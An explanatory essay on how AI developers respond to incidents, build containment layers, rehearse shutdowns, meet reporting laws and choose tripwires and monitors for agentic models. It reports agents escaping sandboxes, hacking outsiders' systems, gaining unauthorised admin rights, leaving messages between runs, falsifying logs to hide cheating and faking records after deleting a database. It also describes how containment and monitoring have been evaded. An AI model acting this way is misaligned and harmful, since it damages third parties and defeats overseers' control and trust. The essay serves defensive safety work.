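Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), deals with incidents only indirectly. The version that took effect on 8 July has no section on incident response. It makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. Staff who believe the company has broken the policy may report this anonymously, and can choose a recipient who does not report to the officer. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety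 risk, it must promptly notify its board. Such a channel would suit employees like those who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring, but it is for breaches by the company, and an agent can behave dangerously without anyone having broken the policy.

The policy commits Anthropic to delay development or release in two situations, both of which depend on how its competitors are doing. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause. The policy leaves legal duties to separate documents. One is the compliance plan Anthropic published for California's AI law, which covers how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

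Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has a procedure that looks more like a tripwire. The company sets alert thresholds a little below the level at which a model's capabilities could cause severe harm. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level and write a response plan. The thresholds are based on what a model can do, and an agent well below all of them could still act unexpectedly. The framework treats incidents mainly as information for updating risk assessments. Its one paragraph on governance says that the company has allocated responsibilities and has escalation procedures, but doesn't describe them. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that part thin.

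METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found that eight include conditions for halting development. These conditions mostly apply when a model becomes dangerously capable before the safeguards are ready, so they give an on-call engineer little help in deciding how to respond to an odd log entry.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives supporting quotations and reasoning for each score. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

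On risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, the median score was 20%. A company that combined the best practices would have scored 75%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the documents use phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause in development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. They graded the companies' promises, which may differ from the companies' actions. The scores are for earlier versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind documents, not the 2026 versions.

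Companies may have a legal reason to stay vague. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A company that publishes a 30-minute limit risks a fine it could avoid by promising only "appropriate" action. Developers can keep precise rules in an internal plan, but then outsiders have to trust that the plan exists and that staff follow it. An independent auditor with access to the plan could check both.

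### Rehearsing the plan

A playbook costs less than most security work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists in the field to rank possible projects. Respondents ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, though not among the ten most important projects. But staff may misread a plan they have never used, and the tools it depends on may not work. Different kinds of rehearsal reveal these two problems.

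In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an invented incident one piece at a time to the people who would respond to it. They say what they would do, whom they would call and which part of the plan allows it, but nobody touches a real system. The exercise tests judgement and authority. It can show that two engineers rate the same event at different levels, or that the person on call is allowed to stop an expensive run but would not dare to.

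The scenario has to be uncertain, because everyone will agree to stop if the facilitator opens with an agent stealing its own weights. A better exercise might begin with a minor alert during a hacking evaluation, three days before a release, with the safety lead on a plane. Another team should have an earlier warning about the same service, so that the exercise also tests whether anyone finds it. The facilitator records how long each decision took and what people disagreed about, and the developer then rewrites the parts of the plan that caused trouble.

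A live shutdown drill tests the systems used to stop a run. Staff start a harmless job on the machines and services a real run would use, then order a stop without warning the people on call. They measure the time from the order until the last process ends, and check whether any copy kept running, whether the logs survived and whether the agents' credentials stopped working. A drill that compared the list of running models with the machines' own records might have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July.

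OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. A live drill is the obvious way to test whether they reach every evaluation. A drill interrupts other work and, for a released model, could interrupt customers, but the developer can limit the disruption by first moving a small share of traffic to the fallback service. Stopping a harmless job doesn't show that the shutdown would work against an agent that had taken control of the tools, so in at least one exercise the team should assume that the usual dashboard is unreliable.

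A sensible schedule would put a tabletop exercise and a drill before the first large training run of each new model, and repeat both when the staff or the infrastructure changes. The run should not begin until someone has fixed any faults found in these exercises that would have prevented a stop.

### When the law requires a report

Some incidents also start a legal clock. The deadlines differ, as do the events that trigger them:

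| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable public authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
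| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for companies that have signed it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the 15-day rule would formalise what many developers already do. However, the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning an event on the scale of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control over a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, but only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury.

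Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Of the reportable categories, this is the closest to an agent with a conflicting aim, and the developer must judge both whether the behaviour was deceptive and how far it raises the risk. New York amended its act to follow California's approach closely, so the main practical difference is New York's shorter deadline.

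Most unexpected behaviour therefore falls outside these state laws. A developer need not report an agent that cheats on a test, ignores a shutdown instruction in an experiment or leaves messages for other agents, unless the deception category applies. Nor would it have to report the bookkeeping run in the example above. Even a break-in at another company that hurt nobody and did limited damage would be reportable only if it qualified as deception of the developer.

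The EU Code goes further here. Its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks and the escape of a model's weights, including when the model itself copies them out. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. These duties come from a law on models that companies place on the EU market, so it is less clear how they apply to a research model that never leaves the laboratory.

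These deadlines start when the developer learns or determines something, and a company that doesn't record who knew what and when may be unable to show that it met them. That is why the specimen plan involves lawyers at level 3, before anyone knows whether the event is reportable. The deadlines are also much too long to limit harm. A company whose systems an agent has entered needs to be told within hours, and neither California's 15-day deadline nor the EU's five-day deadline guarantees that.

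## Building the containment

A plan can cover what staff should do when a run crosses a limit, but the developer has to build the limits into the containment. Because nobody reliably knows what the system is pursuing, the developer should base them on what the system could do with its access, not on what anyone expects it to want. Suppose an agent has to check 200 invoices against a ledger. If it can only read the invoices and ledger and write to one new file, the worst it can do to the company's accounts is produce a bad file. If the developer trusts the agent and gives it an accountant's login, it could also pay the wrong people, however well it has behaved so far.

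To apply this principle, the designer lists everything a run can read, change or contact, then asks what a skilled and hostile person could do with the same access in the same time. If the company couldn't tolerate that outcome, the access is too broad. OpenAI takes a similar position in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning a model's tendency to behave as its developer intends, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research.

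### Five layers and the damage each one bounds

The first layer separates the agent's code from the host, the physical computer it runs on. One host usually serves many runs. Developers often keep the runs apart with containers, which hide each run's files and processes from the others and cap its processor time and memory. But all the containers on a host share its kernel, the central program that controls the hardware, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. A small virtual machine gives each run its own kernel, as The Stack explains. An agent that takes over everything inside it then controls one temporary machine, which staff can delete. This layer doesn't limit the connections the run has permission to make.

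Network limits deal with those connections. They have to sit outside the sandbox, on equipment whose settings no run can change, because an agent that has taken over its sandbox can rewrite any rule stored there. The safest arrangement blocks every destination except the few the task needs. The designer also has to check what each permitted destination can reach. OpenAI's package service was such an indirect route in July, and OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is not enough in such cases. A developer could instead copy the necessary packages in advance to a server that has no outside connection and accepts no changes from agents. Network limits bound the harm to other people's systems and restrict what can leave the company, including the model's own weights.

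The third layer is credentials, the passwords and digital keys that a service checks before accepting a request. Each run should get its own credential, which permits only what the task requires and expires when the run ends. If 1,000 runs share a credential that lasts a month and one agent leaks it, somebody else may have the access of all 1,000 runs for weeks. With separate credentials that last six hours, the same leak exposes one run's access for six hours at most. Separate credentials also show which run made a request. Expiry doesn't help if agents can reach the system that issues credentials, because they could issue themselves new ones. That system should be on a separate network, and no service that agents use should hold its keys.

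Storage needs the same separation. Each run should start with a private copy of its files and send its results to a collector that agents cannot read. The developer then erases the rest. This confines each agent's discoveries, mistakes and deliberate changes to its own run. OpenAI's agents used shared storage to leave messages and also to replace a trusted piece of testing software with their own version, although OpenAI found no evidence that another run loaded it. Complete separation is difficult because agents can signal through almost anything that one run can alter and another can observe.

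Logs, the last layer, reduce how long an agent can act unnoticed and how much staff have to guess afterwards, but they don't restrict what it can do. Equipment outside the sandbox should write them to a store where nobody with access to the research network, including its administrators, can alter or delete them. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face attack sometimes tried to erase or falsify their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. It also saw attempts to alter the record of tool use, but none of these affected the logs that its graders and monitors received.

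Other parts of OpenAI's logging were weaker. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a vulnerability that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

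### Why the layers must fail independently

Two layers protect much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a stolen administrator password. That cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each layer's remaining failures have probability 0.009, so they coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or roughly 1 in 900, which is about eleven times the rate if all failures were independent. Staff who tested either layer alone would notice no difference, because each layer still fails with probability 0.01.

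Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. It also determines how much a third layer is worth:

| Arrangement, with each layer failing 1 time in 100 | Chance that all the layers fail together |
|---|---|
| Two layers with no shared cause | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two layers with a tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 900 |
| Three layers with the same tenth shared by all | About 1 in 1,000 |
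| Two layers with a tenth shared, plus a third with no shared cause | About 1 in 90,000 |

A third layer of containment makes the arrangement a hundred times safer if it depends on different software and different administrators from the first two, but it adds almost nothing if it shares their weakness.

These figures are useful for comparing designs, but they don't predict escapes. Ordinary faults occur at random, but an agent may search for flaws, and a flaw that one run can exploit is usually available to every run of the same design. The number of runs also matters. With 10,000 separate runs, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means one expected escape, and a rate of 1 in 900 means about eleven. If the agents can communicate, one agent's success may allow all of them to escape.

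The designer looks for shared causes of failure by asking which layers depend on the same password, machine, program or person. OpenAI's package service was one such cause, because an agent that took it over could bypass the limits on both storage and outside connections. Staff can also test the layers by switching one off while a harmless program tries to get out. If it escapes, the other layers were not providing independent protection.

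A layer should also fail shut, meaning that it blocks all traffic when it breaks. If a broken filter lets all traffic through, an ordinary fault can give the AI system a way out. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a service that must give permission before OpenAI's research models produce any output. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests from frontier research until it recovers. The drawback is that a fault in one service can now halt that research.

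### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI had to change an environment that was already in use. Immediately after the July breach, it paused its most capable models (frontier models) in research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code and then decided case by case which work could resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

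The design OpenAI described in August assumes that an agent may take over any single run, service or machine. Code from high-risk or untrusted models has to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster, the larger group of machines that includes the sandbox. Connections can go only to approved destinations, and further controls are meant to stop a run, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits. OpenAI intends for agents to have few routes out, if any, even if they take over an entire cluster.

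OpenAI is also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force when nobody needs them. Its new alarms include decoys, and it regularly uses its own models to attack the environment and look for weaknesses.

The strictest rules covered all hacking-related work and Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still paused because staff had not yet moved them to the new environment. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because it needed that research to judge the model.

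The August rules still allowed some internet access. High-risk runs could use only a service that supplied stored pages, and only where the work required it, but researchers could apply to fetch live pages through the same service for other research. Much of the August report describes work that was still under way, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI intended than of how secure the environment was at the time.

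### Training without the internet

By October, OpenAI had removed live internet access for frontier models in training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for both training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation".

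Agents still have browsers, coding tools and applications, but they use them in what OpenAI calls an "offline world". It contains a search index, copies of web pages and a message board, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI addestra i modelli AI senza accesso ad Internet*. Agents can communicate only with other authorised agents. The message board is a sensible addition, because agents had previously improvised ways to communicate and it gives them a permitted one.

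The offline world existed by 20 September, when a model got out of it through a configuration error, although press reports presented it as new in October. OpenAI paused frontier training and assigned teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, to look for other weaknesses. The agents had the code and configuration details, worked on isolated copies of the company's infrastructure, and used hundreds of billions of tokens.

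OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that the testing agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a way to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. The result suggests that a designer should treat each exception to the containment as a possible way out, even one that supports the safeguards.

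According to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI states that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than saying that no route existed. It means the containment relied partly on monitors to notice an escape and on a person or program to stop the run in time.

OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network rules and informed its suppliers. The agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on, which is encouraging, but OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that nobody knows about today. Diario TI notes that all this comes from the company's own account, not a full independent audit.

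The rule was still in force on 18 November 2026, when OpenAI repeated that frontier training should have no live internet access. Its testing teams continue to attack the environment. OpenAI plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget reports that the company did not describe those improvements. Without a stated test, outsiders can't tell whether a future relaxation reflects better safeguards or commercial pressure. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic had also begun training without internet access earlier in October.

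### When somebody sets up the box wrongly

Several of the failures in 2026 required no sophisticated escape, because a person had left a connection open. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, reported such a case to OpenAI on 29 July. In its exercise, models were told to attack a fictional target in a simulated network and that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the fictional target's name happened to match a real web address. According to OpenAI (2026), a model attacked the real website, apparently believing it was part of the exercise, and then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond that site's data, but its audit was continuing.

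A model with no harmful aim damaged an outsider's website because the network allowed it to. A stronger instruction to stay inside the test would not have helped, because the instructions misstated where the test ended. This is another reason to limit what a system is able to do instead of relying on instructions.

Anthropic had similar failures. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In October its share filing described four models that reached real systems during tests with an outside partner, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Web access was supposed to be off during the tests, but an error had left the environment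 online. One model kept working on an impossible task until it gained administrator access to another organisation's system, where it changed settings and accessed a person's private data. Anthropic notified those affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

The filing may be a fuller account of the July incidents, since both disclosures concern hacking tests wrongly left online. However, NDTV calls the failures in the filing "previously undisclosed", and the filing does not name the organisations involved, so the match is unproven.

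The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected its agents to the live internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but it didn't specify how they could use the internet. In an evaluation that began on 25 July, the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real outside accounts and services while looking for a way into the simulated network. The other 17 involved another developer's models.

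The institute regards the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, but the evaluation had already been running for three days. A clearer prompt would take almost no effort and would probably help. A network filter that allowed downloads from a list of tool sites and blocked everything else would have been more dependable, and would have kept much of the realism the institute wanted.

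Developers can catch many configuration errors with routine checks:

1. Before each run, a harmless program with the agent's exact permissions tries to contact an outside address, the host and another run's storage. The run starts only if every attempt fails.
2. The program repeats these attempts during the run, because settings change. OpenAI notes that security gaps can result from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.
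3. Fictional targets have names that cannot exist on the public internet. Internet standards reserve the ending ".test" for such purposes.
4. Someone outside the test team compares the prompt with the actual network settings.
5. Every run has a time limit that equipment outside the sandbox enforces, so that an error nobody notices can't continue for 34 hours.

Independent layers provide a second defence against such mistakes. After its own configuration error in September, OpenAI blocked the route in two separate layers, so one wrong setting should no longer open it.

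The same checks have to cover outside evaluators, who often receive models with some safeguards turned off. In August OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of tests with them, how it assesses requests for internet access, and what it expects of them on isolation, credentials, monitoring and conditions for stopping. Irregular, one such evaluator, is writing a paper on safe practice for hacking evaluations. It has also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment, so one evaluator's mistake can affect several companies.

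### What isolation costs

Researchers had studied boxing before Bostrom's 2014 book. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "oracle", a system that can act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would remain potentially dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who read its answers. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for software sandboxes in which researchers could study intelligent programs while guarding against information leaks, manipulation of staff and attacks from inside the sandbox.

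A long-standing objection is that containment strict enough to trust may leave an agent too restricted to be useful, because each permission that makes it more useful also gives it something to misuse. An agent with no outside connections can't break into another company, but it also can't book a flight or repair a customer's server.

Containment is also expensive. OpenAI says that its new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. Complete physical separation, or air-gapping, would cost more. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said air-gapping would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and that he doubts the extra security would justify the expense. OpenAI's offline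 environment is a compromise that keeps some outside connections so the company can operate and monitor its experiments.

Isolation can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. OpenAI found that models probed their environment more during training when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The hacking evaluation in July showed a similar pattern. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A developer who cuts off the internet therefore has to remove or rewrite tasks that depend on it. It would also help to give agents a way to report that a task is impossible, and to reward them for using it correctly.

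Containment also makes tests less realistic. An evaluation on stored pages can't fully measure what a model would do with the live web, which is why the UK institute connected its agents to it. Behaviour also depends heavily on the setting. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A result from a research sandbox may therefore overstate the danger in a product, though it could also understate it if the model recognises that it is in a sandbox.

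The case for isolating training is still strong. OpenAI itself judges that training doesn't need the live internet, so the company gives up little by removing it. Weak containment also affects what a model learns, because training can reward an agent for getting round a limit. OpenAI found that probing outside the permitted bounds increased during one of the training runs behind the July attack. A tight sandbox prevents many of those attempts from succeeding and so from being rewarded.

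The objection is strongest when a model is ready for use, because customers want agents that can act on real systems. OpenAI widens access in stages, from research to internal use and then public release, with a safety review before each step. As access grows, the company relies less on sandboxing and more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding product. Containment gives the developer time to gather evidence about both, but tests in a closed environment can't fully show how a system will behave once it has wider access.

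## Choosing the signals that should stop work

Containment limits what a run can reach, but staff also need to know when to stop it. A developer can set a tripwire on what a model can do, what it does, or what happens to the machines around it. Most tripwires that companies have published concern what a model can do, which is the weakest of the three as evidence of what it will pursue.

### A capability reached

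Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes that developers make commitments in an if-then form. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will delay development or release until they are. He calls the capability in such a commitment a tripwire, and suggests five criteria for choosing one:

1. There is a plausible account of how the capability could lead to harm.
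2. The safeguards are difficult to arrange. If they were cheap, the developer could adopt them at once and would not need a trigger.
3. Without the safeguards, the damage could be very large. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is exact enough to guide the design of a test.
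5. The capability might appear fairly soon.

The first of Karnofsky's six candidates is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, and the second is the ability to help a moderately resourced state build far more damaging ones. The third is raising such a state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services, and the fourth is dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws. The fifth is making professional persuasion much more effective for its cost. The sixth, automating or greatly accelerating AI research, is the most closely connected to unknown goals. Karnofsky argues that rapid changes in how developers build AI could make dangerous goals more likely, so a plan for detecting them should exist before a model gains this ability.

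Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the first weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Limit evals are expensive, so developers would mostly use cheaper tests of the skills they require, since a model that fails a cheaper test would probably fail the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval may still be harmless in practice, but developers would have no stricter test to show this, so Karnofsky thinks they should act as if the danger were real.

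Karnofsky presents all this as a starting point, and his damage estimates are informal. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared contain capability thresholds, most commonly for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, so only this level can hold up training. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

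A capability threshold shows how much damage a model could do if it had a wrong goal, and therefore how sensitive the other tripwires should be. It gives no direct evidence about the model's goals, since a model may be able to break into a bank and never try. In the earlier formula for stopping a run, *H*, the harm that a stop would prevent, is larger for a more capable model, so the developer should stop on weaker evidence. If a model that can barely program makes an odd network request, the developer could wait until morning to deal with it, but if the model is at the Critical level for hacking, the developer should respond immediately.

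### A behaviour observed

Behavioural tripwires provide more evidence about a system's goals. Three behaviours are especially useful as signals: acting outside the task, contacting other agents without approval, and giving false reports of the work.

OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, although its interface had no way to set one. The agent gained administrator rights that the task had not given it, changed the time and received a reward. In this case, assuming that the agent would finish the task predicted its behaviour better than assuming that it would stay within its permissions. The case doesn't show whether the agent would exceed its permissions in a task without a fault, or whether it would resist correction.

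A trend is more informative than a single event, provided staff measure the right thing. In the training run mentioned earlier, serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply while the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant. A tripwire on the overall rate would have missed the change, so developers should count serious cases separately. They also need to do this during training; OpenAI found this trend only by rereading the models' reasoning after the incident.

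Contact between agents is not always a bad sign. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and some of the improvised contact began when an agent left itself a note on a shared service or tested whether it could write there. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. The tripwire should therefore fire when one run reads an unrelated run's writing through any channel other than the official tool. Such an event shows that separate runs can influence one another, but not that they share an aim.

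False reports are harder to interpret. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a 2025 case in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed the deletion was irreversible. The Institute concludes that the system was hiding its mistake to prevent people from intervening. That may be right, but language models also make things up for no apparent purpose. Either way, staff can no longer rely on the system's account of its own work, which is enough reason to stop it. A single false claim to have run a test is less serious, and the specimen plan would only log it.

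### A signal from the infrastructure

The third option is to watch the machines. A developer can plant a password or file that no task needs and attach an alarm to it. OpenAI's new decoys are an example. The alarm will rarely go off by mistake, since no legitimate program should touch the decoy. More ordinary signals include unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission.

These signals don't depend on what an agent writes about itself. The alerts that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from monitoring the network, a service or its accounts. A decoy secret might have made the 19 July alert easier to understand. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were reading the 956 stored secrets at 14:43 UTC that day, nearly three hours before responders began to stop the runs. If one of those secrets had been a decoy, responders would have had an alert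 that ordinary work could not explain, and a different decoy for each research environment would also have shown them where the activity came from.

However, a decoy reveals very little about goals. It shows only that something looked where no task had sent it, which could have been an agent, a human intruder or a badly configured backup program. An agent can also do serious harm without touching a decoy. In a hacking evaluation, agents may be supposed to collect passwords from their target, so the decoys have to be outside the target. The developer also has to keep the list of decoys out of any code or documents that agents can read.

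### Four tests of a good tripwire

A good tripwire passes four tests. Staff set it before the run begins. They can observe it, preferably in records that the agent can't alter. It is hard to explain away. And it leads to one definite action. Here are some vague concerns with tripwires that could replace them:

| Vague concern | Tripwire | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is behaving suspiciously | A run without internet permission receives a reply from an outside address | Stop every run in that environment |
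| The agents seem to be coordinating | A run reads a message from an unrelated run outside the approved tool | Stop every run in that environment and cut off the service they used |
| The model is becoming less honest | The share of sampled reports that the logs contradict doubles between two checkpoints | Pause training |
| Somebody is looking for passwords | A program uses a decoy password | Stop the run responsible or, if nobody can identify it, every run in that environment |
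| The model is getting too good at hacking | The model passes a test that staff chose in advance | Pause further training until the named safeguards are in place |

The third test is the easiest to get wrong. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders were looking at network scanning during a hacking evaluation, so an innocent explanation was readily available. To avoid this ambiguity, staff can spend an hour before the run listing every harmless event that would set off each tripwire. They should narrow any tripwire that ordinary work would set off. A new explanation after the alarm may justify restarting the run later, but it should not cancel the stop.

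Some important signals can't pass all four tests. For example, OpenAI's monitors look for deception and sabotage, and no log entry proves either. Another AI model has to read the transcript and make a judgement, which staff can dispute. These signals are still useful, but the developer should decide in advance what score will pause the run, rather than leave each case to whoever is on call.

### Seven warning indicators

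The Institute for Security and Technology published its list of indicators in February 2026, after interviews, two simulated crises and four closed-door discussions with AI companies and researchers. It borrowed the approach from military intelligence, where analysts work out what an enemy would probably do before an attack and then watch for it. The Institute calls the expected behaviour an indicator and a documented instance of it an indication.

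| Indicator | Meaning | Signs that the Institute mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing another goal while appearing to behave as intended | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, or working with other AI systems to escape control | No specific measurement |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use, or to different users |
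| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Old behaviour returning after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or help beyond what is allowed | Unusual connections, permission requests or data transfers |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong objective in new situations | Good results in training but failures or harmful methods elsewhere |
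| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing good behaviour during use | Unrecorded changes to the model, unexpected retraining |

The list helps a developer check whether it has overlooked something, but some items work better as tripwires than others. Staff can observe unauthorised resource acquisition in network and account logs, but to identify scheming they would have to judge the system's aims, which nobody can yet do with confidence.

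The Institute also proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, but the Hugging Face attack shows why it would be hard to use during an incident. The attack fits level 1, which covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations, because it came out of an evaluation. It also fits level 4, which includes cases that combine three or more indicators and cases of measurable harm. The agents obtained unauthorised access, coordinated outside human control, falsified records and damaged another company. This ambiguity matters less for the Institute's main purpose, which is to help policymakers follow the risk across the whole field, than for a responder who has half an hour to decide and needs one answer.

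### Why most alarms are false

Serious events are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of a developer's million daily runs involve something serious. The monitor catches 90% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each day it raises 9 true alarms (0.9 × 10) and about 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,990), so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real.

Now suppose the developer adds a second check, which keeps 90% of the true alarms but only 1% of the false ones:

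| Stage | Serious runs | Harmless runs | Share that is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | About 8 | About 10 | 45% |

The second check leaves few enough alarms for people to examine. If a person needs 15 minutes to examine an alarm, 1,009 alarms take about 252 hours, or a full working day for 32 people. Eighteen alarms take four and a half hours. OpenAI requires staff to clear a severe alert within 30 minutes or pause the activity, which is realistic only when few alarms reach them. The developer still needs people on every shift, because the 18 alarms can arrive at any time.

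In exchange, the developer misses about two of the ten serious runs each day, one at each stage. The eight it catches are enough to reveal the problem if all ten come from the same bad habit in the same model, but if the runs are unrelated, one of the missed runs could be the worst. These numbers also depend on the second check making different mistakes from the first. A misleading explanation in a transcript could fool two AI models that both read it, so the second check should use other evidence, such as network records.

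Automatic stops should become broader as the evidence improves. Pausing one flagged run during the second check costs almost nothing, even 1,000 times a day. If each needless stop of a whole environment costs the $50,000 assumed earlier, false alarms would cost about $50 million a day if the system stopped environments at the first alarm, compared with $500,000 if it waited for the second check. A sensible system would pause the single run automatically at the first alarm, and stop the whole environment if the second check agrees or fails to finish in time. A decoy alarm could skip the second check because it has so few innocent causes.

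Published accuracy figures can be misleading if they come from a setting where the behaviour was common. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable OpenAI model during training. The monitor caught 95% of the cases in which the model used either of two cheats on coding tasks, but 60% when it could see only the model's actions and not its written reasoning. About 77% of the full monitor's alarms matched one of the two cheats, and some of the others may have correctly flagged other misbehaviour. But these cheats had spread to nearly every training task. If they had been as rare as 10 in a million, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would have been false.

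### OpenAI's test of its new monitors

The same caution applies to OpenAI's retrospective finding that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI does not report how many harmless runs the monitors would have flagged on the same days. The result is impressive if there were only a handful, but if there were thousands, staff might have taken too long to reach the alert that mattered.

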